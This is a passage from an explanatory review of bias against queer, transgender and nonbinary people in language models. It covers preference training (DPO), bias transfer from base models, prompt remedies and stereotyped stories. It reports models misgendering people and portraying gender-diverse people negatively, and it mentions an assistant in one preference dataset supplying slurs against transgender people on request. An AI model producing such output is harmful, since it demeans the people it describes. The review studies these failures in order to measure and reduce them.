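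Some rewrites also turned queer couples into straight ones. One text began "Kelsey and I are getting married! I can't wait to call her my wife". The opening doesn't give the writer's gender, but Gemini's version had Kelsey "make an honest man out of me". In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". These and other errors, such as turning one person who uses "they" into several people, affected 2.2% of the data. Kotek and colleagues collected the rewrites in April 2025, so rates for current models may be lower.

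Whether a model appears to misgender someone can also depend on how researchers test it. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) adapted three misgendering datasets so that six open models could either choose from a list of pronouns or write freely. The two methods gave conflicting results for 20.2% of test items overall and 24.2% of those with "xe". When the researchers read 2,400 of the free texts, they found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or job title. Llama 70B did this particularly often for "xe". Some models also added gendered words, such as "Elizabeth is a girl" after a prompt that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his.

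Counting pronouns would not detect that last error. Avoiding pronouns is harder to judge because it misgenders nobody, but a model that avoids them only for people who use "xe" still treats those people differently.

### How direct preference optimisation works

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*: one that a rater chose (*y*₍c₎) and one that the rater rejected (*y*₍r₎). The usual assumption, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out, is that each answer has a hidden reward *r* and that raters tend to choose the answer with the higher one:

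P(*y*₍c₎ preferred) = e^*r*(*x*, *y*₍c₎) / (e^*r*(*x*, *y*₍c₎) + e^*r*(*x*, *y*₍r₎)).

One approach trains a separate reward model to estimate *r*, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

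*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π₍ref₎(*y* | *x*) ].

Here π is the model in training and π₍ref₎ is the reference model. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the two together. (The full expression has another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels out when comparing two answers.) Putting this reward into the first formula gives the penalty that training tries to reduce:

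loss = −log σ( β log [ π(*y*₍c₎ | *x*) / π₍ref₎(*y*₍c₎ | *x*) ] − β log [ π(*y*₍r₎ | *x*) / π₍ref₎(*y*₍r₎ | *x*) ] ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer drops faster.

If training worked perfectly, the final probability of each answer would be proportional to

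π₍ref₎(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β).

DPO therefore multiplies the starting model's probabilities rather than replacing them, so a bias can survive even when raters are fair. Suppose a starting model gives stigmatising continuations to 20% of prompts about transgender people and 5% of prompts about cisgender people. Suppose also that raters penalise such text by 0.1 units of reward for both groups, and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a stigmatising continuation by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, for both groups.

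| Stigmatising continuations | Starting model | Raters penalise them for both groups | Raters penalise them only for cisgender people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 20% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Cisgender people | 5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

When raters are fair, stigmatising text about transgender people falls by more than half, but it remains over four times as common as such text about cisgender people. In the last column, the bias comes from the preference data. If raters overlook stigma against transgender people, preference training makes the inequality much worse, even though the model's output becomes less hostile overall.

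### Sixteen models compared by training stage

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* tested what happens in practice. It took two Pythia and two Llama models and compared four versions of each:

- the base model;
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- a version that went straight from the base model to DPO;
- a version that had supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

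All the preference-trained versions used the same three public datasets, which their developers had chosen to make models helpful and harmless.

The study gave each model 90,000 disclosure prompts from TANGO, combining 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating the identity. A classifier labeled each continuation's portrayal of the person as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the percentage of negative continuations for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl".

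| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO from the base model | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

The paper's figures show that DPO from the base model clearly reduced the gap only in the two Pythia models. The gap barely changed in Llama 7B and more than doubled in Llama 13B, although the paper reports a significant reduction in three of the four models. Supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, a common sequence, widened the gap in three models and did not change it in the fourth.

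These results suggest that a model's starting bias does not determine its final bias, contrary to what the title implies. The gaps in the four base models ranged from 3.9 to 14.7 points, but after both stages of training they ranged from 13.1 to 15.5. Llama 13B had by far the smallest gap at first and ended up much like the others. The most likely explanation is their shared training data, though four models are too few to be sure.

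The classifier may also inflate the gaps if it scores words such as "genderfluid" as negative regardless of context. This matters less when comparing training stages, because the prompts and identity words stay the same.

In one of the paper's examples, the Llama 13B base model described a bigender person's transition as slow but important. After DPO, the model described the person as "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. In a sample of texts that were neutral before DPO and strongly negative afterwards, the most frequent themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. Negative text isn't always hostile, and a story about a transgender person losing a job may be sympathetic and realistic. But a model that turns most disclosures into tragedy gives a narrow portrayal, which a person who has just come out may find discouraging.

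### What training rewarded

The study also used WinoQueer in an unusual way. For 15,600 pairs, it compared how much DPO changed the probability of a stigmatising sentence about a queer person with the change for the same sentence about a cisgender person. The table shows how often the sentence about the queer person had the higher implicit reward, which is based on this change. A rate of 50% would mean no overall difference.

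| Model | DPO from the base model | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Llama 7B | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| Llama 13B | 74.4% | 91.5% |

These rates measure what preference training changed, whereas ordinary WinoQueer scores would measure which sentence the final model gives the higher probability. They don't show that training made stigmatising sentences more likely. Suppose both sentences in a pair start with a probability of 0.0010, and DPO lowers the one about a transgender person to 0.0008 and the one about a cisgender person to 0.0004. The sentence about the transgender person has the higher reward because its probability fell less. The pairs also include the general labels "queer" and "LGBTQ", so the rates don't describe transgender and nonbinary people alone.

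Even so, at rates of 70–90%, training usually favoured the sentence about the queer person, the opposite of what developers would want. This outcome was only weakly related to the reference model's bias on a pair. The correlation was at most 0.21 in the Llama models, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and it was negative in three of the four preference-trained Pythia versions.

The preference data may explain some of these results. A search for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" found 1,043 examples in a dataset taken from Reddit, 250 in one built from conversations with an assistant, and 12 in a third. The Reddit examples include arguments about whether transgender athletes should compete. In one of the assistant conversations, a user asks for insults aimed at transgender people and the assistant supplies a list of slurs.

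If a rater has to choose between two bad answers, the better one may still be offensive. DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data uses only the chosen answers, so the model learns to imitate an offensive answer without the worse one for comparison. The paper proposes this as an explanation for the wider gaps but did not test it by changing the data.

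Separate reward models can also carry over a bias from earlier training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found lasting traces of the original model in the reward model's scores. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama by the same developer with the same preference data scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The differences persisted when Christian and colleagues trained reward models themselves under identical conditions.

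That study concerned general values rather than attitudes to particular groups. Elle tested seven reward models on questions about stereotypes and found that they could reward stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes they rewarded varied by model. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably correct this. Some test questions are about sexual orientation, but the main results combine them with questions about race, religion, age and other characteristics. These results show that reward models can pass on stereotypes, but not how strongly the models favour stereotypes about queer people.

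### Less open hostility, but lasting associations

The two Pythia models provide the clearest before-and-after evidence that preference training can help. Applying DPO to the base model reduced the gap in negative portrayals by about a quarter to a third.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Llama 3 70B, and found no bias in their answers to explicit questions. This is consistent with preference training having reduced open hostility but doesn't prove that it did, because the study did not test the same models before that training.

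An indirect test gave a different result. The models had to match positive and negative words with either "transgender" or "cisgender". The bias score is the proportion of words matched with "transgender" that are negative, plus the proportion matched with "cisgender" that are positive, minus 1. If a model matches four negative words and one positive word with "transgender", and the reverse with "cisgender", its score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Random matching would give an average score of about 0.

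In both English and Spanish, most scores were above zero, with consistent bias in words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. But the models had to assign every word to one group or the other, so a model might match "dangerous" with "transgender" because it recognises a common prejudice, not because it would apply that prejudice to anyone. Hirsch and colleagues show that the association is still available to the model, but the word test alone can't show when it affects an answer.

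### Changing the starting model or the preference data

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* compared starting DPO from the base model with starting it from the supervised fine-tuned model, and its two tests gave different results. On TANGO, starting from the base model produced a smaller gap in all four models. On WinoQueer, starting from the fine-tuned model gave a less biased reward in three of the four. TANGO is probably the better guide here because it measures what the final model writes, whereas the WinoQueer rates measure change from two different starting points. But developers use supervised fine-tuning to teach models to follow instructions, and the study did not test how useful the models were without it.

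Better supervised fine-tuning data might avoid this trade-off, because the gap had already widened at that stage in three of the models. Developers could remove chosen answers that stigmatise transgender people, or replace them with answers that decline an abusive request without repeating the abuse. Deleting every example that mentions transgender people would create the same problem as C4's blocklist and leave the model with even less to learn from.

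The paper suggests expanding the preference data with comparisons that target the most common kinds of stigma. Claims that transgender and nonbinary people are mentally unstable made up 15–30% of the stigmatising sentences that the DPO models favoured, as did claims that their identities aren't real. The paper also suggests giving some preference examples more weight than others, but it tested neither idea.

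Developers might not know whether such changes worked. The study surveyed the public documentation of 15 leading preference-trained model families and found bias benchmarks that covered men and women but rarely anyone else. Only the Claude models' documentation described checking the preferences themselves for bias.

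## Does bias in the base model predict bias in use?

Filtering a corpus, fine-tuning on queer text and improving preference data all change the model, but users benefit only if the change carries through to the products developers build on it. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named the underlying assumption the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into the tasks developers adapt it for and cause harm there.

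If bias in the base model predicts bias in use, reducing it once could improve every product built on that model. Otherwise, the effort may be wasted, and a good WinoQueer score does not ensure fair treatment. The evidence is mixed. Researchers who retrained models for a task mostly found weak or unreliable links, while those who only changed the prompt found strong ones. Few of these tests included queer people.

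Most of the tests measure a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so at a correlation of 0.5 that share is a quarter. A developer choosing between base models needs to know whether the less biased model stays less biased in use. That requires comparing many models, but several of the best-known results come from comparing occupations or identities within one model.

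### Models retrained for a task

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier test of the assumption. They studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. The usual upstream measure checks which words lie close together. For a word *w*, a set of career words *A* and a set of family words *B*, it calculates

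*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*),

where the cosine is close to 1 for vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The embeddings are biased if *s* is higher for male words than for female ones.

The researchers raised and lowered this bias, fed each set of embeddings into a language system, and checked whether the system's errors changed with it. In English coreference resolution, they found a moderate positive correlation with one method of making embeddings and none with another. They found no overall relationship in English hate speech detection. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

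Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked model, to predict people's occupations from their biographies and to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The toxicity task covered 50 identity words, including "gay" and "homosexual". Before fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa fill in a word describing a person with each identity, and scored how negative its suggestions were. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned the identity.

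Consistent with the hypothesis, the two measures had a correlation of 0.59 across identities and 0.43 across occupations. "Gay" and "homosexual" had especially high bias on both measures. Steed and colleagues then replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, which removed everything RoBERTa had learned from its corpus, and fine-tuned again. The pattern of downstream bias nevertheless stayed much the same, and the bias against "gay" did not fall. Reducing RoBERTa's gender bias with a debiasing algorithm before fine-tuning also had little effect. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

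The paper concludes that the fine-tuning data matters much more than the base model, but another of its experiments suggests a different reading. The researchers removed comments that mentioned the identity words from the fine-tuning data, then trained classifiers with and without pretraining. The table shows the correlation between each classifier's pattern of bias across identities and that of the standard classifier.

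| Base model | Identity words kept in fine-tuning data | Identity words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.00 (the standard classifier) | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source could produce much of the pattern without the other, and it disappeared only when both were gone. The pretrained classifier even flagged a text consisting of nothing but the word "gay". So the base model's bias does carry over, but a developer who repairs only the base model may see little improvement, because the task data teaches the same prejudice again. (The comparison is imperfect, since the toxicity classifier with random weights was right only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for the pretrained one.)

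This fits a more hopeful result from 2021. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce its bias, then adapted it to new tasks. According to Steed and colleagues, the results show that such an intermediate step can help.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They tested whether models with more unequal scores across gender, race or religious groups in the base model were also more unequal when classifying or writing text. The 24 correlations for sentiment and toxicity ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few of these, and none of the five for stereotypes, were significantly positive.

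This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. A measure of inequality ignores direction, so a model biased against Muslims and one equally biased against Christians can get the same score. Seven of the 19 models were also unsuitable for the writing tests. With the remaining 12, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected.

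### How mismatched measures can hide a link

A rough test weakens any correlation it is part of. Suppose the true correlation between a model's bias and its bias in use is 0.8. Suppose also that each test's score has a correlation of only 0.5 with the bias that researchers want to measure, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. The correlation between the scores will then be

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.

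A researcher might mistake this for no link. If each test correlated at 0.9 with its target, the measured correlation would be about 0.65.

A bias test of a base model and a bias test of a system built on it may measure different associations. WinoQueer includes the claim that bisexual people are confused, while a moderation filter may make errors because people use "gay" as an insult. A model could learn one association without the other, so a low correlation between the two tests' results wouldn't show that the filter's bias came from somewhere other than pretraining.

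Cao and colleagues tried to correct such mismatches, which helped in some cases but didn't reveal a consistent link. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one upstream test with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender, but stayed at 0.41 for race. When they limited a comparison of racial stereotypes to the groups that both tests covered, the correlation rose only from −0.18 to 0.08.

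Whether two measures of bias agree can depend on the text used to compute them. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, studied RoBERTa classifiers trained in different ways to predict occupations from biographies. They measured how easily gender could be extracted from each classifier's internal representations and how unfair its predictions were. When both measures used the biographies, the internal measure accounted for 57% of the variation in unfairness (*r*² = 0.567). When the internal measure used sentences from a different dataset, WinoBias, it accounted for only 2.5% (*r*² = 0.025). Both measures were applied to classifiers that had already been fine-tuned, so the experiment tests whether the measures agree but not whether a base model's bias survives fine-tuning.

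The mix of people in the test data can reverse a result. In the original biographies, occupations with more women tended to have higher precision for women than for men, with a correlation of 0.71. After Orgad and Belinkov discarded biographies to balance the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation was −0.89.

If the tests for bias in the base model and bias in use contain the same sentences, any oddity in a sentence can push both scores in the same direction. The correlation between the scores will then be high partly because of these shared errors.

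### One measure before and after prompting

Sivakumar and colleagues, a team at Apple, measured bias the same way before and after adapting the models, which they did only through prompts. Their main dataset was WinoBias, whose 3,160 sentences each contain two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they took how often the model picked it when the pronoun was male and subtracted how often the model picked it when the pronoun was female. If a model picks "nurse" in 30% of sentences with a male pronoun and 70% of those with a female one, the bias for "nurse" is −40 points. The model's overall bias is the average size of these differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

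In the upstream test the model continued the text, and in the downstream test it answered a multiple-choice question about the same sentence. Across 40 occupations, the upstream and downstream results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in each of four models. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when Llama 3 8B was first given 20 to 100 worked examples. Asking that model to reason step by step made no difference to the correlation. The paper's text says such reasoning made the answers fairer overall, but its table shows a bias of 34.4 points with reasoning and 27.8 without.

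The models had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. This probably doesn't explain the result, because versions of Mistral and Falcon without that training gave correlations of at least 0.96.

A correlation this high shows that the same occupations stayed skewed in the same direction. It doesn't show that the amount of bias stayed the same. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The overall figures did change, and by different amounts:

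| Model | Bias before prompting | Bias with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |

The least biased model remained the least biased, but the most biased one became the second least biased. Four models are too few to tell whether an upstream score helps a developer choose a model.

The test is also very different from use in a real product. Both measurements used the same model weights and the same sentences, so the high correlation partly shows that a model responds similarly to similar questions. Lum and colleagues compared abstract tests with realistic writing tasks and found no such agreement.

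Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no claim about causation. They came closest to a causal test when they disabled Mistral's ten most biased attention heads, small components that determine which words influence each other. This reduced upstream bias from 34 to 27 points, but they don't report whether it changed the model's answers to prompts.

### Sexual orientation and the BBQ benchmark

WinoBias covers only the pronouns "he" and "she". For other characteristics, Sivakumar and colleagues used a smaller version of BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Its questions describe people from different groups and ask, for example, which of them did something wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues used only the questions whose text gives the answer, leaving out those where the only correct answer is that nobody can tell.

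BBQ questions come in negative and non-negative forms, such as "Who was rude?" and "Who was polite?" A group's bias score is the number of times a model picks that group on negative questions, divided by the number of times it picks the group on all questions. A score of 0.5 means no bias. If a model picks the gay person 50 times, 30 of them on negative questions, the score is 0.6.

For sexual orientation, the correlation between scores before and after prompting was 0.47, which accounts for only 22% of the variation. Some of the rest could be due to chance or to differences in how the model processes a multiple-choice question. The correlation was 0.69 with three worked examples in the prompt and 0.75 with another prompt that contained no remedy. The share of variation explained therefore ranged from 22% to 56% on the same questions, depending on the prompt.

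These figures come from a single model, labelled Llama 3 8B in the table but Mistral in one sentence of the text. It answered about 92% of the questions correctly. If negative and non-negative questions are balanced for each group, a model that got everything right would score 0.5 for every group, so any differences would come from the 8% or so of answers that were wrong, which are too few to avoid noisy scores.

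The correlation for age was at least 0.98, but this doesn't show that bias about age transfers more than bias about sexual orientation. The age comparison had only two groups, old and not old, which produce two clusters of points. A straight line fits two tight clusters almost perfectly, so a correlation near 1 or −1 is nearly automatic. The paper reports no result for gender identity.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

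Prompts are easy to change, so an instruction that removed bias would be very useful. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Apple research, reports that asking Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality lowered its bias from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Asking it to embrace misogyny raised the figure to 32.8. In all four models, the correlation with upstream bias stayed at 0.92 or higher whether the prompt encouraged or discouraged bias.

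The 2025 paper tested more elaborate methods. In one, which its developers call causality-based, the model works with neutral placeholders before it sees the original words. Another puts a statement that reverses the stereotype, such as "all flutists are men," before the question. The table shows overall gender bias, in points, when the prompt contains no worked examples.

| Model | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotype |
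|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 25.8 | 5.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 29.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 15.9 |

The paper concludes that no method consistently stops bias transfer, because the correlation fell below 0.7 in some models and not in others. For the people affected, however, the size of the bias matters more than the correlation, and neutral placeholders reduced bias by more than a third in all four models, even where the correlation stayed above 0.85. (The exact reduction for Mistral is uncertain, because the paper prints identical results for Mistral and Llama 3 8B before any remedy, probably by mistake.) The placeholders also lowered Falcon's accuracy from 93% to 77%.

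Reversing the stereotype was riskier. In Llama 3 70B, it nearly tripled the bias and flipped its direction, giving a correlation of −0.80. Asking a model to explain or reconsider its answer mostly made little difference, though it slightly increased the bias in Llama 3 8B.

None of this shows what would work for queer people. For sexual orientation, the paper reports the correlation and the accuracy after each remedy, but not the size of the bias. Neutral placeholders left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.42. Giving the model a role and asking it to reflect reduced the correlation to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 54%, so the model may have stopped answering sensibly. Reversed stereotypes would be a poor choice for queer people even if they worked, since telling a model that all gay men are masculine replaces one generalisation with another.

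### One model, opposite verdicts

If prompting leaves a model's biases in place, it might seem that any good test would find them. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, show that this isn't so. The researchers, who work at the company Enkrypt AI, gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias and seven tasks. Their stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice, and 0.5 means no preference. These are the results for two of the models, averaged over all nine kinds of bias:

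| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Judge which of two sentences is more plausible | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Write a longer text | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Choose a group to fill a blank | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choose how a story continues | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Assign two people to roles | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly opposes stereotypes when judging plausibility but strongly favours them when completing sentences. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

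Kumar and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they say makes models avoid stereotypes in tasks that openly test for bias but reproduce them in tasks that don't. Yet in their own results, four of the seven models stereotyped more, on average, in the open tests. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 0.85 on those and 0.47 on the indirect ones. So the results depend heavily on the task, but safety training is a doubtful explanation.

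The scores also exclude refusals, so a model that refused 99 prompts and gave one stereotypical answer would score 1. Some prompts strongly encourage stereotypical answers. The role task tells the model to assign people according to "common societal perceptions", so a high score may only show that the model recognises a prejudice, as in the word test by Hirsch and colleagues.

Kumar and colleagues do not include sexual orientation among their nine kinds of bias. They include trans men, trans women and nonbinary people, but combine them with men and women in a single gender category. The average score for this category is 0.65, with scores ranging from 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.82 for one version of Grok 4.1. We cannot tell from this average how the models treated transgender or nonbinary people, who could have fared much worse than the average or somewhat better.

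### Why retraining and prompting may differ

The earlier and later results plausibly conflict because fine-tuning trains a model on new data, which can overwrite an old bias or teach it again. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned before.

Research on models that connect images and text suggests the same. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied versions of CLIP and found that bias before adaptation had little bearing on bias afterwards, because different versions converged when researchers adapted them to the same language model. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that, without further training, such models' biases did carry over into image and text retrieval. Like the versions of CLIP, the four language models in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* converged after training on the same preference data.

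However, the two groups of language studies differ in more than retraining. The fine-tuning experiments mostly used small models and measured bias one way in the base model and another way in use, while the Apple experiments used larger autoregressive models and a single measure. Any of these differences could explain some of the contrast. Separating their effects would require prompting and fine-tuning the same model for the same task, with the same measure throughout, which none of these studies did.

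Most chatbots don't clearly belong to either group, because developers fine-tune them and users then prompt them. The effect of fine-tuning itself seems to vary. Instruction tuning hardly changed which occupations Mistral and Falcon associated with men or women (the correlation was at least 0.98), but supervised fine-tuning roughly tripled Llama 13B's gap in negative portrayals of transgender and nonbinary people.

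The direct evidence for queer people is limited to results for a set of identity words in one toxicity classifier and one model's results on BBQ. None of the studies here tests transfer separately for transgender or nonbinary people, or checks whether models that score worse on Felkner and colleagues' benchmark do more harm to queer people in an actual task.

Researchers could run such a check on open models. They could score each model on WinoQueer, have the model moderate harmless posts by queer people, and count how many posts it wrongly removes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they would need about 29 models, which is more than Cao and colleagues had. They would need even more if several were versions of the same model, because those would probably behave alike.

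## Stories and descriptions written by chat models

Chatbot users read what the model writes but never see the probabilities behind a paired-sentence score. Companies advertise chatbots as creative writing assistants. A story can stereotype a character without containing a hostile sentence, so researchers look for stereotypes by comparing many stories, role-played conversations and descriptions of people from different groups.

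### Warmth and competence

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) based their measure of stereotypes on social psychology's Stereotype Content Model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues introduced in 2002. The model places the stereotype of a group on two scales, warmth (traits such as friendly, sincere and trustworthy) and competence (traits such as capable, confident and intelligent). A stereotype can be high on one scale and low on the other, as when people see a group as kind but incapable.

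Amy Cuddy and colleagues later found that people tend to feel contempt for groups they see as low in both warmth and competence, and to harass or neglect those groups more. This is a good reason to measure how warm and competent queer people seem in a model's text. However, Cuddy's research concerns views people already hold, so it doesn't show that reading a chatbot's stories changes anyone's views.

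In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez put similar questions to 97 people and three now-old models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B). The questions were about how society views each of seven groups, not about the respondent's own views. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how well traits such as "competent" describe a group. They also chose the most fitting trait from a list and supplied words of their own.

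People rated nonbinary people lowest for competence, followed by women, bisexual people, gay men, lesbians, heterosexual people and men. They rated women highest for warmth. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 produced a similar pattern, but their ratings were higher overall, ranging from 3 to 4 rather than from 2 to 4. In Gemini's ratings, the groups that scored high on one scale tended to score low on the other. The models' rankings correlated strongly with people's for competence and moderately for warmth, although a moderate correlation across only seven groups could easily be due to chance.

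The words that respondents supplied themselves are more revealing. These were the most frequent ones:

| Group | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |
| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood |
| Gay men | flamboyant, weak, kind, loud, outgoing | creative, resilient, stylish, empathetic, diverse |
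| Lesbians | masculine, strong, manly, butch, loving | empathetic, resilient, strong, confident, diverse |
| Heterosexual people | normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative | traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest |

Ostrow and Lopez emphasise that GPT-3.5 follows people closely in how often its words relate to warmth or competence, but the words themselves are very different. Where people reported insults, GPT-3.5 mostly gave compliments. It described all four queer groups as "diverse", which isn't really a trait that one person can have. Its portrayal is more narrow than hostile. The other two models kept some familiar stereotypes. Both described gay men as "flamboyant", and Gemini described bisexual people as "confused".

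### From survey answers to stories

Because people rarely use chatbots to answer surveys about stereotypes, Ostrow and Lopez also tested creative writing. They used five prompts, such as a request for a story about a character from a given group, and ran each one five times. That should give 25 texts per group from each model, but the paper reports 50. They collected the nouns, verbs and adjectives from the texts and counted how many related to warmth or competence.

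They classified the words with a psychological dictionary. If a word wasn't in it, they compared the word's vector with the average vector for their warmth and competence terms. This second step may be unreliable because opposites such as "warm" and "cold" often have similar vectors, so describing a character as cold could add to the warmth count.

The stories matched the survey less closely than the models' direct answers did. Groups that people rated higher for competence still tended to get more competence words, but most groups got more warmth words than competence words. To find the words most distinctive of each group, Ostrow and Lopez divided a word's frequency in texts about that group by its frequency in all the texts. For example, if "challenges" made up 0.4% of the words about nonbinary people and 0.1% of the words overall, the ratio would be 4.

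Chat models often used words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", when writing about nonbinary people, bisexual people and lesbians. In one story, villagers condemn a bisexual character as "a deviant". In another, "whispers and sideways glances" follow a nonbinary character. By contrast, a man learning to climb grows stronger and more confident.

The experiment shows that these models could produce a story of rejection from a simple request, but not how often they would, because there are no figures for how many stories contained such scenes. The lists of distinctive words are also noisy, as one would expect from so few texts. The top word for men in GPT-3.5's stories is "dragon", and "mountains" is on its lists for both women and lesbians.

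### Three ways to detect a narrow portrayal

*Unequal Voices* used far more text, with about 18,600 responses from each of four open models in each of five settings: housing, medicine, work, letters of recommendation and conversations with a friend. The prompts gave one speaker an identity but left the topic fairly open. The researchers compared queer identities, such as "gay man", with explicitly non-queer ones, such as "cis man", and with plain "man", "woman" and "person".

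In one example, a friend asks about the coming holidays. Gemma 3 27B, playing a cisgender man, describes plans for a small gathering at his parents' home. Playing a gay man, it writes that his family doesn't understand him, and that an aunt asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Both answers are believable. The concern is that conflict over identity keeps appearing in queer characters' answers when the question wasn't about it.

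The researchers first removed the identity terms and trained a simple classifier to predict each speaker's group from the remaining words. The table shows, for conversations with a friend, the share of each group's texts that the classifier identified correctly.

| Model | Queer | Stated non-queer | No stated identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 91% | 83% |
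| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 48% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 81% | 66% | 33% |

Across all models and settings, the share was significantly higher for queer texts in 38 of 40 comparisons. However, this measure favours whichever group the classifier predicts most often. A classifier that labelled every text queer would score 100% for queer texts and 0% for the rest. Queer identities account for 20 of the 32 phrases in the prompts, so if the training texts kept those proportions, the classifier could have leaned towards the label "queer" for ambiguous texts.

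The words that the classifier relied on are harder to dismiss. In Llama's conversations with a friend, "bookstore", "pronouns" and "journey" were among the words most typical of queer characters, while "engineering" and "sports" were typical of characters stated to be non-queer. In Qwen's, words such as "advocacy" and "community" were typical of queer characters, and words such as "electrician" and "plumbing" were typical of stated non-queer ones. Two of the six prompts for these conversations concern jobs, and one asks the character directly where they work.

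The second method compares topics instead of words. A program sorts the responses into topics, and the researchers calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two groups' topic shares. For shares *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ *P*ᵢ log₂(*P*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log₂(*Q*ᵢ / *M*ᵢ).

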